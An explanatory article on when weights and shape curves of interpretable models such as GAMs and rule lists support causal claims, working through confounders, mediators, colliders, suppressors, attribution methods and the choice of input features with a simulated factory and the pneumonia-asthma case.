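# Causal claims from feature-based interpretable models, and what feature selection leaves unexplained

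## Interpretable models and the three kinds of claim made from them

A feature-based interpretable model predicts an outcome from named input variables, called features, by a calculation that a person can read from start to finish. A hospital might use one to predict a patient's risk of death from age, blood pressure and a few diagnoses, and a bank might use one to predict default from income and past debts. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces such models to the linear regressions of Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet at the beginning of the nineteenth century and to research on decision rules around the middle of the twentieth. A black box, by contrast, is a model whose calculation people can't read, either because it is too complicated to follow or because its owner keeps it secret.

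Because readers can see how an interpretable model works, they easily read its workings as findings about the world, such as that age raises the risk or that debt causes default. This inference is sometimes sound but often isn't. Much depends on which features the model was given and how they came to be included.

### The model classes

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys field-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. In their general formula, training minimises the average prediction error plus a constant C times a penalty for models that are hard to understand. For tabular data, the penalty usually includes the number of features or rules, and C sets how much accuracy the builder will give up for a shorter model.

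The simplest class is the linear model, a weighted sum of the features. Each weight is how much the prediction changes when its feature increases by one unit and the others stay the same. A scoring system is a linear model with small whole-number weights. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. For example, being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, having two or more prior arrests adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A table then converts the total into a risk. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, a risk of 11.9%. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and the maximum of 4 means 95.3%.

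A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and g is a fixed transformation, which for yes-or-no outcomes usually turns a probability into log-odds. Each function f takes only one feature, so it can be plotted as a curve, called that feature's shape curve. Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another doesn't change any prediction, so, as *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains, the usual practice is to centre each curve so that it averages zero over the population. The height of the age curve at 50 is therefore a contribution relative to that average, not an absolute risk.

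The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves come from boosted decision trees, which are many small trees that each correct part of the error left by the earlier ones. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released an open-source version in *InterpretML*. It trains on one feature at a time, cycling through the features in very small steps so that their order does not matter. Each finished curve is in effect a lookup table, and the program predicts by looking up one number per feature and adding them. In the paper's example, the curve for age climbs between 20 and 50, which means that the predicted probability rises over that range. The software can also detect pairs of features that act jointly and add a term for each pair.

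Rule lists and decision trees use conditions instead of sums. Rudin's example is a rule list that the CORELS algorithm learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The whole model is: if the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years; otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest; otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest; otherwise, predict no arrest. CORELS minimises the share of misclassified cases plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an additional rule is included only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

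Symbolic regression, finally, searches for a formula that is both short and accurate. It combines operators such as addition, multiplication, logarithm and sine into candidate equations, then keeps and recombines those that fit well. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, ran it on simulated factory data and got an equation for energy consumption based on two features, productivity and the number of workers. That equation is wrong, and it comes up again below because the error is instructive.

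A person decides what to record and which columns to offer a model. A plain linear regression or GAM then keeps all of them, while other procedures discard some. The LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, shrinks many weights to exactly zero, and greedy forward selection starts from an empty model and keeps adding whatever improves prediction. CORELS chooses its conditions while it fits, and so does RiskSLIM, the algorithm behind the scoring system above. In practice, people and algorithms often both shape the choice of features. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came when people read the models, found faults in the data and rebuilt the features. When an algorithm chooses the features, it usually selects them for predictive accuracy, without regard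 to whether they cause the outcome.

### Three claims from one curve

Suppose a factory fits a GAM to its production batches and the shape curve for the number of workers slopes upward. A manager could take any of these from it:

- Enter a larger number of workers, leave the other inputs alone, and the predicted energy use goes up.
- Batches with more workers tend to use more energy.
- Putting more workers on a batch would make it use more energy.

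The opening statement is a claim about the model. It can be checked against the curve alone, without data or outside knowledge, because the curve is the model's calculation. The statement about batches in general is a claim about the population. The statement about putting more workers on a batch is a claim about an intervention, and a manager who wants to save energy needs this third kind of claim.

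A model claim can be true while the matching population claim is false. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 features and an outcome, all independent random noise, and trained boosted trees on a small sample. The best possible model would have ignored every feature, but the trained model relied on a number of them, as measured by how far each feature moved its predictions. A measure of how much each feature helped on fresh data was zero for all 20. Boosted trees are a black box, but the same can happen with transparent models, because a linear regression fitted to a small sample of noise also returns nonzero weights.

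More data fixes that fault, but not the one *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes with a suppressor, a feature that has no association with the outcome but still receives weight because it cancels noise in another feature. The suppressor's weight is real and stable, but the statement "this feature goes with the outcome" is still false.

### Causal vocabulary, with wet ground

The intervention claim needs a few more terms. A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct causal influence as an arrow from cause to effect. Molnar and colleagues give an example in their history of the field. Today's weather influences tomorrow's weather and also wets the ground, so a forecaster who has no record of today's weather can still make a useful prediction from whether the ground is wet. In the graph, one arrow runs from today's weather to the wet ground and another to tomorrow's weather. Today's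 weather is a confounder, a common cause of the feature (wet ground) and the outcome (tomorrow's weather). The wet ground is a proxy for today's weather, meaning a feature that carries information about a variable the model does not have.

If someone hoses down the yard, the ground is wet because of an outside intervention. This is written do(ground = wet) to distinguish it from observing that the ground is wet. The probability of rain tomorrow is high given an observation of wet ground, but given do(ground = wet) it is the same as on any other day. On the graph, the intervention removes every arrow that points into the variable and keeps the arrows that point out of it.

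The same puddle has a different role when the outcome changes. If the question is why people slip on the path, rain acts by wetting the ground, so wet ground is a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects the outcome. If there is also a lawn sprinkler on a timer, wet ground is a collider, a common effect of two variables. Rain and the sprinkler are unrelated, but they become linked if we look only at mornings when the ground is wet, because if the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. Zapata Gonzalez's rule is that holding the middle variable fixed removes the association that runs through a confounder or a mediator, and creates one at a collider. This matters for interpretable models because each feature added to a linear model or a GAM is another variable held fixed when someone interprets the others.

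It is easy to build a model that is accurate, transparent and causally misleading. Molnar and colleagues give a clear example in their paper on pitfalls. They simulated data from a causal graph in which every relationship is linear with a coefficient of 1, then fitted a linear model to five features. The model accounted for 94% of the variance in the outcome, with weights of 0.329, 0.323, −0.327, 0.342 and 0.334. Only the first two features are causes of the outcome, and a reader could not tell this from the weights.

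Zapata Gonzalez's simulated factory shows how large the errors from such a mistake can be. He wrote the equations himself, so the right answers are known. Batch size drives both the number of workers and the energy used, but the number of workers has no effect on energy. Every model he trained on all the variables nevertheless gave substantial importance to the number of workers. Predictions were still accurate on ordinary test data, where the GAM's total error was 0.22% of total energy use and the symbolic formula's was 0.75%. Under the intervention do(size = 300), which sets every batch to 300 units, the GAM's error rose to 10.2% and the formula's to 42.4%. The formula failed because it contains productivity and workers but not batch size, so changing the batch size cannot change its predictions.

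Part of the error comes from how he posed the question. He gave these models the new batch size and left their other inputs at the old values, whereas in the factory changing the batch size would also change the number of workers. But a manager who moves along one shape curve and reads off the result does the same thing.

### What "spurious" means

People commonly call the link between workers and energy a spurious correlation. In statistics, the term means an association that is not causal and arises by chance or from a common cause. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined 65 papers and found that machine learning researchers also use four other standards, often implicitly. They call a correlation spurious when it is irrelevant to the task, when it fails to generalise to new data, when a human would not use it, or when it does harm.

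All four complaints apply to one of their cases. Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals, and the network picked up on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in a slightly different position at each hospital. The token has nothing to do with lungs, it will mislead the network at a fourth hospital, no radiologist would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt somebody.

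In other cases, a correlation meets one standard but fails another. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it holds every month and would be useful for prediction. Conversely, Bell and Wang regard the correlation between mentions of minority groups and online abuse as a stable fact, because those groups do receive a great deal of abuse, but a filter that relies on it will still penalise innocent posts.

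From here on, "spurious correlation" means an association between a feature and the outcome that does not come from the feature causing the outcome. This is slightly wider than the statistical sense, since it also includes associations in which the outcome causes the feature. A spurious correlation in this sense need not be unstable, useless or harmful. Whether it holds at another hospital or in another year has to be checked separately.

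### The case for interpretable models, and two warnings

Rudin made the best-known argument for preferring these models in high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She objects to keeping a black box and building a second, simpler model to explain it. She reasons that if the explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and a reader cannot tell where. It may also use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. In the terms above, ProPublica used evidence of an association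 to draw a conclusion about how a model works.

Her other main point is that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. The three CORELS rules quoted earlier are about as accurate in Broward County as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. The length of COMPAS is itself a problem, because if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all questionnaires contain an error. Other results support her for data in tables with meaningful features. Nori and colleagues compared an EBM with standard black boxes on five datasets, all at default settings, and found it equally or almost equally accurate. On the income data, it scored 0.928 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.922 for XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. Rudin and colleagues later restated the claim more carefully. They grant that extreme sparsity nearly always reduces accuracy somewhat,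 and deny only that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

None of this bears on the intervention claim, and Rudin does not say that it does. Her paper uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, "as opposed to an explanation of how the world works". She does claim that transparency helps people catch confounding. The X-ray network also reacted to the word "portable", which appears in some of the images and indicates the type of machine. Rudin is confident that people would have noticed this problem if the model had been interpretable. Experiments can test this prediction about the people who read a model.

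The same paper on pitfalls by Molnar and colleagues warns against reading models causally. They point out that standard training exploits associations, so a model may use causes of the outcome, its effects, and variables that merely help to reconstruct something unmeasured. A feature's importance to the model does not reveal which of these it is. They add that even a model built only on direct causes can misguide action, because intervening on one feature may change the others. They do name conditions under which a curve gives an average causal effect, but those conditions involve assumptions about the world as well as the model.

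Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn the warning into a requirement that anyone making a claim state its estimand (the exact quantity in question), the intervention that would reveal it, and the rival hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart. They write about the internals of large language models, but the requirement suits a GAM just as well. In a pilot count of 186 claims from 50 papers on language model internals, the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. The exact share deserves little weight because it depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

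For the curve relating workers to energy, the estimand might be the difference in average energy use between do(workers = 20) and do(workers = 10). The intervention would be to reassign staff while keeping batch size unchanged. If nobody recorded batch size, the rival explanations include that extra workers increase energy use and that large batches require both more workers and more energy. Both would produce the same upward curve.

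## What a weight or a shape curve measures

The weight on a feature depends on which other features are in the model. If batch size is missing, the weight on the number of workers includes part of its effect. For a linear model, the exact amount follows from a few lines of algebra.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose a factory's energy use y depends on the number of workers x and the batch size z:

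y = βx + γz + e

Here β and γ are the effects of one more unit of x and of z, and e is noise unrelated to either. Every variable is a difference from its own average, which removes the need for a constant. An analyst who has no record of batch size regresses y on x alone. To find the resulting weight, split z into a part that rises in proportion to x and a remainder r that is uncorrelated with x:

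z = δx + r, where δ = Cov(x, z) / Var(x)

Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = (β + γδ)x + (γr + e)

Neither r nor e is correlated with x, so the regression gives x a weight of β + γδ, which is the omitted-variable formula. The term γδ is the effect of z on y multiplied by how much z tends to rise with x. It is zero only if z has no effect of its own on y or is uncorrelated with x. It can also be negative, and large enough to give the weight the opposite sign to the true effect.

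Suppose batch size z has variance 1, the number of workers is x = z + noise, and energy use is y = x + 2z + noise, where the noise terms are independent with variance 1. Larger batches get more workers, and, unlike in Zapata Gonzalez's factory, the workers use some energy. Then Var(x) = 2 and Cov(x, z) = 1, so δ = 1/2. Regressing y on x alone gives a weight of 1 + 2 × 1/2 = 2, although adding a worker raises energy use by only 1.

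More data would not change the weight of 2, because it isn't an estimation error. Entering one more worker into the model does raise the prediction by 2, and batches with one more worker do use 2 more units on average. Only the intervention claim is false. If an algorithm chooses the inputs, whether it keeps z also determines whether x gets a weight of 1 or 2.

### One regression, two kinds of effect

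With both features in the model, the weights are 1 for x and 2 for z, as in the equation that produced the data. Enlarging a batch by one unit raises energy use by 3 units, because the larger batch also brings in one more worker. This is the total effect of z. The weight of 2 is only the direct effect, which excludes the effect through the mediator x, but a manager might mistake it for the full increase in energy use. Regressing y on z alone gives the total effect of 3, even though that model explains only 82% of the variance in y, against 91% for the model with both features.

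Epidemiologists call the resulting mistake the Table 2 fallacy. In many medical papers, Table 1 describes the patients and Table 2 lists the weight of every variable in one regression. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) introduced the name and showed why readers should not interpret all those weights the same way.

Westreich and Greenland give the example of a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. Age and smoking may affect both HIV infection and stroke, so the researchers include them in the model. If these are the only confounders, the weight on HIV is its total effect on the log-odds of a stroke. The weight on smoking is only a direct effect, because the model holds HIV status fixed and so excludes any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. The weight on age excludes any effect through smoking or HIV status,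 since the model holds both fixed. Westreich and Greenland point out that it corresponds to a strange intervention, in which people grow older while someone keeps their smoking and HIV status constant.

So far, each weight is at least a causal effect of some kind. They then add an unmeasured variable U that affects smoking and stroke but nothing else in the diagram. The weight on HIV is still correct, because U is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the model holds fixed. The weight on smoking is now wrong, because it includes part of the effect of U. The weight on age is wrong too, because age and U both influence smoking, which makes smoking a collider. Among people who smoke equally heavily, the younger ones are more likely to have a high value of U, so the weight on age includes some of U's effect.

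The same thing happens in the factory example. Suppose an unrecorded variable u, perhaps the hardness of the material, has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with batch size, and each unit of u adds one unit to energy use. Once z is known, x carries no further information about u. The regression on x and z therefore still gives the correct value of 1 for x, but it gives 2.6 for z, whose direct effect is 2 and total effect is 3.

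An EBM's terms for pairs of features have a similar problem. Westreich and Greenland consider a model in which HIV raises the risk of stroke by a different amount in smokers and non-smokers. Even if this difference is real, U could be causing all of it. In that case, persuading people to stop smoking would not change HIV's effect on their stroke risk.

Their remedy is to fit a separate model for each effect. In the HIV study without U, the total effect of HIV requires a model with all three variables, the total effect of smoking requires a model without HIV, and the total effect of age requires a model with age alone. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that one model can't estimate all three effects because it applies the same adjustment to every variable, while different variables need different adjustments. *Reflection on modern methods* also advises that a different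 exposure generally requires a different model. Five years after the Table 2 fallacy got its name, Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, described reading every effect from a single model as still common in published work.

### When a weight or curve is a causal effect

A partial dependence curve extends the idea of a weight to any model. To draw one for x, an analyst sets x to the same value in every row of the data, leaves the other inputs unchanged, runs the model on all the rows and averages the predictions. Repeating this for many values of x traces the curve. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, note that for an additive model this procedure recovers the separate terms. For a linear model, partial dependence is a straight line whose slope is the weight. For a GAM, it is the shape curve shifted up or down by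 a constant, provided the analyst averages on the scale where the curves add up, such as log-odds. One condition therefore covers weights, shape curves and partial dependence.

Zhao and Hastie found that condition by comparing two formulas from separate fields. Write c for all the inputs other than x, and g for the model:

partial dependence at x = average over c of g(x, c)

E[y | do(x)] = average over c of E[y | x, c]

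The lower line is the back-door adjustment, Judea Pearl's formula for calculating the effect of an intervention from observational data. The two lines agree if the model fits well, meaning that g(x, c) is close to the true average of y for those inputs, and if Pearl's formula applies. The formula applies when x does not affect any variable in c, directly or indirectly, and c blocks every path between x and y that begins with an arrow into x. Such paths usually come from common causes. A set of variables that meets both requirements is a valid adjustment set for x.

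In the factory, z (batch size) is a valid adjustment set for x, because x doesn't influence z and z is the only common cause. The weight of 1 on x is therefore the effect of adding a worker. But in the same fitted model, x is not a valid adjustment set for z, because x is an effect of z.

Including more features can make the weights worse estimates of causal effects. Suppose the factory also records the temperature in the hall, w = y + noise, again with independent noise of variance 1. Energy use heats the hall, so w is an effect of the outcome y and, through y, of both x and z. The table lists the weights from four regressions on the same data and the share of variance each regression explains.

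| Features in the model | Weight on x | Weight on z | Weight on w | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | – | – | 73% |
| z | – | 3 | – | 82% |
| x and z | 1 | 2 | – | 91% |
| x, z and w | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 95% |

An analyst who chose the most accurate model would get one in which no weight equals a total effect. That model also gives the temperature a weight of 0.5, although heating the hall would not change y.

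The data alone can't establish whether the condition holds, so Zhao and Hastie require knowledge of the causal graph as well as a well-fitting model and a suitable plot. They use all three to study how air pollution affects house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume, on what they describe as their own subjective judgement, that pollution does not cause any of the other recorded features, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that those features block all the back-door paths. In the partial dependence curves from three black-box models, prices barely respond to pollution until it reaches a fairly high level, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding.

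Their data on 398 car models show how much depends on a feature's position in the causal graph. A car's acceleration is a result of its other recorded properties, such as weight and horsepower, so its partial dependence curve can estimate its total effect on fuel economy. The raw correlation is strong, but the curves are nearly flat and differ in direction across the three models. Country of manufacture influences all the other properties, so its total effect is already visible in the raw averages, where Japanese cars have the best fuel economy and American cars the worst. These differences become much smaller when a random forest holds engine size and the other properties fixed. Concluding from the smaller differences that origin hardly matters would be an example of the Table 2 fallacy.

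Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, adds a requirement of overlap, which means the data must contain enough of the value combinations that the calculation uses. Partial dependence pairs every batch size with every number of workers, including a huge batch with only a few workers. If the factory has never run such a batch, the model's prediction for it is an extrapolation.

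Sometimes people only want to know which features are direct causes of the outcome. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) address this narrower question in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*. They change one input from 0 to 1, hold the others fixed, and average the change in the prediction over the dataset. They prove that this average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause, provided that no relevant variable is missing, no feature is an effect of the outcome, and the model reproduces the true probabilities. The proof also assumes faithfulness, which means that every statistical independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph rather than effects that happen to cancel.

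It is fairly easy to check that every feature precedes the outcome, compared with drawing a full causal graph, but much harder to be sure that no relevant variable is missing. Analysts can calculate bounds on how far an unmeasured confounder might move a weight, but they cannot tell from the model's fit whether one exists.

### Suppressors

The smallest example of a suppressor comes from Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Let s and d be independent, and let

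x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, y = s

The feature x₁ is the outcome y plus a disturbance, and x₂ is the disturbance alone. The best weights are 1 and −1, since x₁ − x₂ = y. Although x₂ is unrelated to y, it gets a nonzero weight because subtracting it removes the disturbance from x₁.

The omitted-variable formula also accounts for this. If s and d both have variance 1, x₂ rises by half a unit on average for each unit of x₁. Without x₂, the weight on x₁ is therefore 1 + (−1) × 1/2 = 1/2, and the model explains only half the variance in y. Without x₁, the weight on x₂ is −1 + 1 × 1 = 0, since x₂ has no association with y.

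*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes how this might mislead a doctor. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A good model will use sex to correct for that difference. A doctor who sees the weight on sex may conclude that one sex is at greater risk, or even that sex helps to cause the disease. The weight on the marker is not a causal effect either, because the disease raises the marker and lowering the marker would not cure anyone.

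Trusting only the features with the largest weights does not protect against suppressors. If x₂ recorded only half the disturbance, its best weight would be −2, twice the size of the weight on x₁. Wilming, Budding and colleagues point out that a penalty on large weights does not reliably remove suppressors either, since the best predictions may depend on them.

Cheng and colleagues find the same pattern in their causal analysis. When they allow for unrecorded direct causes, one kind of false positive is a feature that influences a proxy for such a cause. That feature helps the model clean up the proxy, just as x₂ cleans up x₁. They propose testing each feature for an association with the outcome and not calling it a cause if the test finds none.

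In the factory example, the test would discard a real cause if large batches saved energy, so that y = x − 2z + noise, with everything else as before. Adding a worker would still raise energy use by 1, but by the omitted-variable formula, the regression on x alone gives 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0, and x has no association with y. Cheng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming faithfulness, and an exact cancellation is a coincidence. But one occurs in a famous medical example by the statistician Edward Simpson, which *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* reanalyses. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones die, so treatment appears to make no difference. Sex is a common cause of treatment and death, and treatment gets a nonzero weight once sex is in the regression.

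### Which methods give suppressors credit

Wilming, Budding and colleagues built a benchmark to test how widespread the problem is among attribution methods, which score each feature's importance. They generated 8 by 8 pixel images in two classes, where each pixel is a feature. A signal that differs between the classes appears in the upper left and lower left corners, and a disturbance unrelated to class appears in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner contains only the disturbance, so any importance assigned to it is false. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets of 1,000 images each, at several signal strengths, and applied more than a dozen attribution methods.

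With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but most of the methods, as well as the raw weights, still assigned importance to the upper right corner. The researchers measured how well each method ranked signal pixels above the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median score levelled off at around 0.6 for LIME and permutation importance. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a linear model near it, while permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the error grows. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by averaging over the ways of combining them, did moderately well. The best methods came close to 1, including Pattern, which takes the covariance between each feature and the model's output.

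*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) then derived formulas for a task with two features, one of which is a suppressor. For the example above, where the model is x₁ − x₂, the same calculations give the following results.

| Method | What it calculates | Result for the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Change in the prediction per unit of the feature | −1 |
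| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 2 |
| Partial dependence | Average prediction with the feature set to each value | A line with slope −1 |
| SHAP, ignoring correlations | Share of one prediction due to the feature | −x₂ |
| LIME | Weight in a linear model fitted near one case | Roughly proportional to −1 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change of inputs that flips the decision | Requires changing x₂ |
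| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the model's output | 0 |
| M-plot | Average prediction among cases that have each value | A flat line |
| FIRM | How much the M-plot varies | 0 |

Shuffling x₂ to compute its permutation importance gives the model an error of 2. The variance of y is 1, so this is twice the error of always predicting the average. In the noise simulation by Molnar and colleagues, a check on fresh data identified every useless feature. Such a check will not identify a suppressor, because a suppressor improves the model's predictions.

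The methods that give zero take into account how the features vary together in the data. But their success is somewhat circular, because both papers count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, and Pattern, M-plots and FIRM all measure association with the model's output. For an accurate model, association with the output is nearly the same as association with the outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues also acknowledge that their results cover only linear data, and that real suppressors will seldom be perfectly unrelated to the outcome.

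These methods also don't bring a reader closer to the intervention claim, because they remove false credit for suppressors by bringing back confounding. For the original factory model with both features, an M-plot has a slope of 2 for x, because the average prediction at each value of x again includes the typical batch size. The correct effect of adding a worker was the model's weight of 1, which the M-plot no longer shows. In the altered factory, where large batches save energy, all three methods give x no credit, though it is a cause.

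### Extending the correction to non-linear models

Pattern suits linear models, where one set of weights applies everywhere. Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal to extend it to models such as neural networks. The method fits a linear model around a single case, as LIME does. Using training examples near that case, it then divides each feature's covariance with the linear model's output by the variance of that output plus a small stabilising constant. These ratios replace the weights as the explanation.

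In one test, the outcome depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign, and a third feature contains only a disturbance that also affects the other two features. LIME and two similar methods gave the third feature substantial credit, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. On 64-by-64 images in which shapes of known position determine the class, PatternLocal generally gave less false credit than other attribution methods. The exception was when the shapes could move and rotate against smoothly varying noise, where it did no better than simple edge-detection filters and sometimes did worse. On brain scans with artificial lesions, the regions it highlighted matched the lesions better than LIME's did in the examples shown.

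These results probably overstate how well all the methods work. The researchers tuned each method's settings to match the known correct answers on a validation set, and a hospital with real scans would not have such answers. PatternLocal also needs training examples close to the case in question, and it works best when images line up with one another, as standardised medical scans do. Because it measures association with a local model's output, it cannot separate causes from confounded features any better than Pattern can.

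### The reply that the weight is correct

A defender of interpretable models can reply that nothing in the suppressor example is wrong. The model is x₁ − x₂, so its weight on x₂ is −1 and raising x₂ by one unit lowers the prediction by one. Removing x₂ would lose half the explained variance. On this view, a method that gives x₂ no credit misdescribes the model. Rudin's definition of an explanation as an account of how a model works supports this reply.

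The reply is correct as a model claim. It is also correct about the population in one respect, because among cases with the same x₁, those with a higher x₂ do have a lower y. Wilming and his co-authors don't dispute any of this. Their 2023 benchmark paper separates the features that influence a model, here x₁ and x₂, from the features associated with the outcome, here only x₁. They object to the further population claim that x₂ on its own is associated with y, which they believe people typically infer when told that a feature is important. Their benchmark did not test whether people do infer this. Neither side defends an intervention claim, and any such claim would be false in this example because changing x₁ or x₂ would leave y as it was.

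So the right measure depends on its use. A clinic deciding whether it can stop recording patients' sex needs to know how much less accurate the predictions would be without it, and permutation importance is a reasonable guide. A researcher looking for groups with a higher rate of disease needs associations, and the weight would be misleading for this purpose. Someone choosing a treatment needs an adjustment set, which none of the attribution methods provides.

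Even the claim about the model needs more care than the reply suggests. Zhao distinguishes explaining a machine from explaining the real world, and argues that the first also requires assumptions about how the machine's inputs affect one another. Changing an input can mean typing in a different number or changing the thing the number records. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) has a separate plot for each. A partial dependence plot shows how the prediction responds when the other inputs keep their existing values, and a total dependence plot shows how it responds when they adjust as they would in reality. In the factory model with both features, increasing the typed-in batch size by one unit raises the prediction by 2. Ordering the larger batch and giving the model the new records raises it by 3, because those records also include the extra worker.

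## How a practitioner's choice of inputs changes reliance on spurious correlations

Before fitting a model, a practitioner decides which columns to keep, drop or recode. Each choice can change the weights on all the other features.

### What each choice does

The table shows six common choices of inputs for the factory, where energy use is x + 2z + noise for x workers and a batch of size z. An extra worker adds 1 unit of energy use, and an extra unit of batch size adds 3, 2 directly and 1 through the additional worker.

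| Choice | Variance explained | Weight | Correct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out batch size (a confounder) | 91% → 73% | Workers: 1 → 2 | 1 |
| Add a rough estimate of batch size (a proxy) to workers alone | 73% → 79% | Workers: 2 → 1.67 | 1 |
| Add workers (a mediator) to batch size alone | 82% → 91% | Batch size: 3 → 2 | 3 |
| Add a forecast of delay (a collider) | 83% → 88% | Workers: 1 → 1.5 | 1 |
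| Add hall temperature (an effect of the outcome) | 91% → 95% | Workers: 1 → 0.5 | 1 |
| Record batch size only as large or small | 91% → 81% | Workers: 1 → 1.53 | 1 |

Leaving out batch size harms both the predictions and the causal interpretation, as the omitted-variable formula implies. Additions are harder to judge, because with plenty of data an extra feature never makes a linear regression fit worse. All four additions therefore look like improvements when judged by accuracy, but only the proxy moves the weight towards the correct effect.

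The proxy is an estimate of batch size from the order form, equal to the true size plus independent noise of variance 1. It removes only some of the confounding. The model also gives it a weight of 0.67, although writing a different number on the form would not change the energy use. Including the proxy therefore improves the weight for workers but adds another feature that readers may mistake for a cause.

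Whether including the mediator is harmful depends on what the factory plans to do. The right figure is 3 if it will staff larger batches as usual and 2 if it will keep the same staff.

For the collider, suppose energy use also rises with the hardness of the material, which is unrecorded and unrelated to staffing and batch size. Before each batch, a planner forecasts the delay. Harder material raises the forecast and extra workers lower it, but the forecast itself does not affect energy use. Among batches with the same forecast, those with more workers tend to have harder material, so when the forecast is an input, the weight on workers includes part of the effect of hardness. Workers would get a weight of 0.5 even if they had no effect on energy use. A rule against using later information would not exclude the forecast, because it is made before the batch runs.

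Such a rule would exclude the hall temperature. Including it is an example of leakage, which means that the model uses information nobody will have when they need the prediction. Leakage is easy to miss because the test data usually come from the same records and contain the same column. A planner forecasting tomorrow's energy use has no temperature to enter. If he enters the average instead, the model explains 68% of the variance, less than the 73% from the number of workers alone. So leakage makes the causal reading worse, and the gain in accuracy disappears when the model goes into use.

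Recoding a feature can bring back confounding that the feature would otherwise remove. The last line of the table assumes that batch sizes follow a bell curve and that the practitioner splits them at the average. Batches within the "large" group still differ in size, and the larger ones have more workers, so the weight on workers includes some of the effect of batch size.

Merging features with different effects causes a different problem, because the merged feature's weight depends on how much each original feature varies. Suppose the number of workers is the sum of machine operators, who each add 2 units of energy use, and cleaners, who add none. If the two numbers vary independently with equal variance, the merged count gets a weight of 1, which matches neither the effect of adding an operator nor that of adding a cleaner. If the number of operators has three times the variance of the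 number of cleaners the following year, the weight rises to 1.5, though neither effect has changed. Merging is harmless when the columns are equally noisy measurements of the same thing. A model given the average of two independent order-form estimates does as well as one given both, and the weight on workers falls further, to 1.5.

### The pneumonia model

A well-known case of a misleading feature in an interpretable model comes from a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that a rule-learning program found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care,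 and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression and 0.5 for guessing. The researchers still chose logistic regression because, although it had learned the same asthma pattern, they could see the weight and change it. They could also have corrected the networks for asthma, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they had no way to know what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

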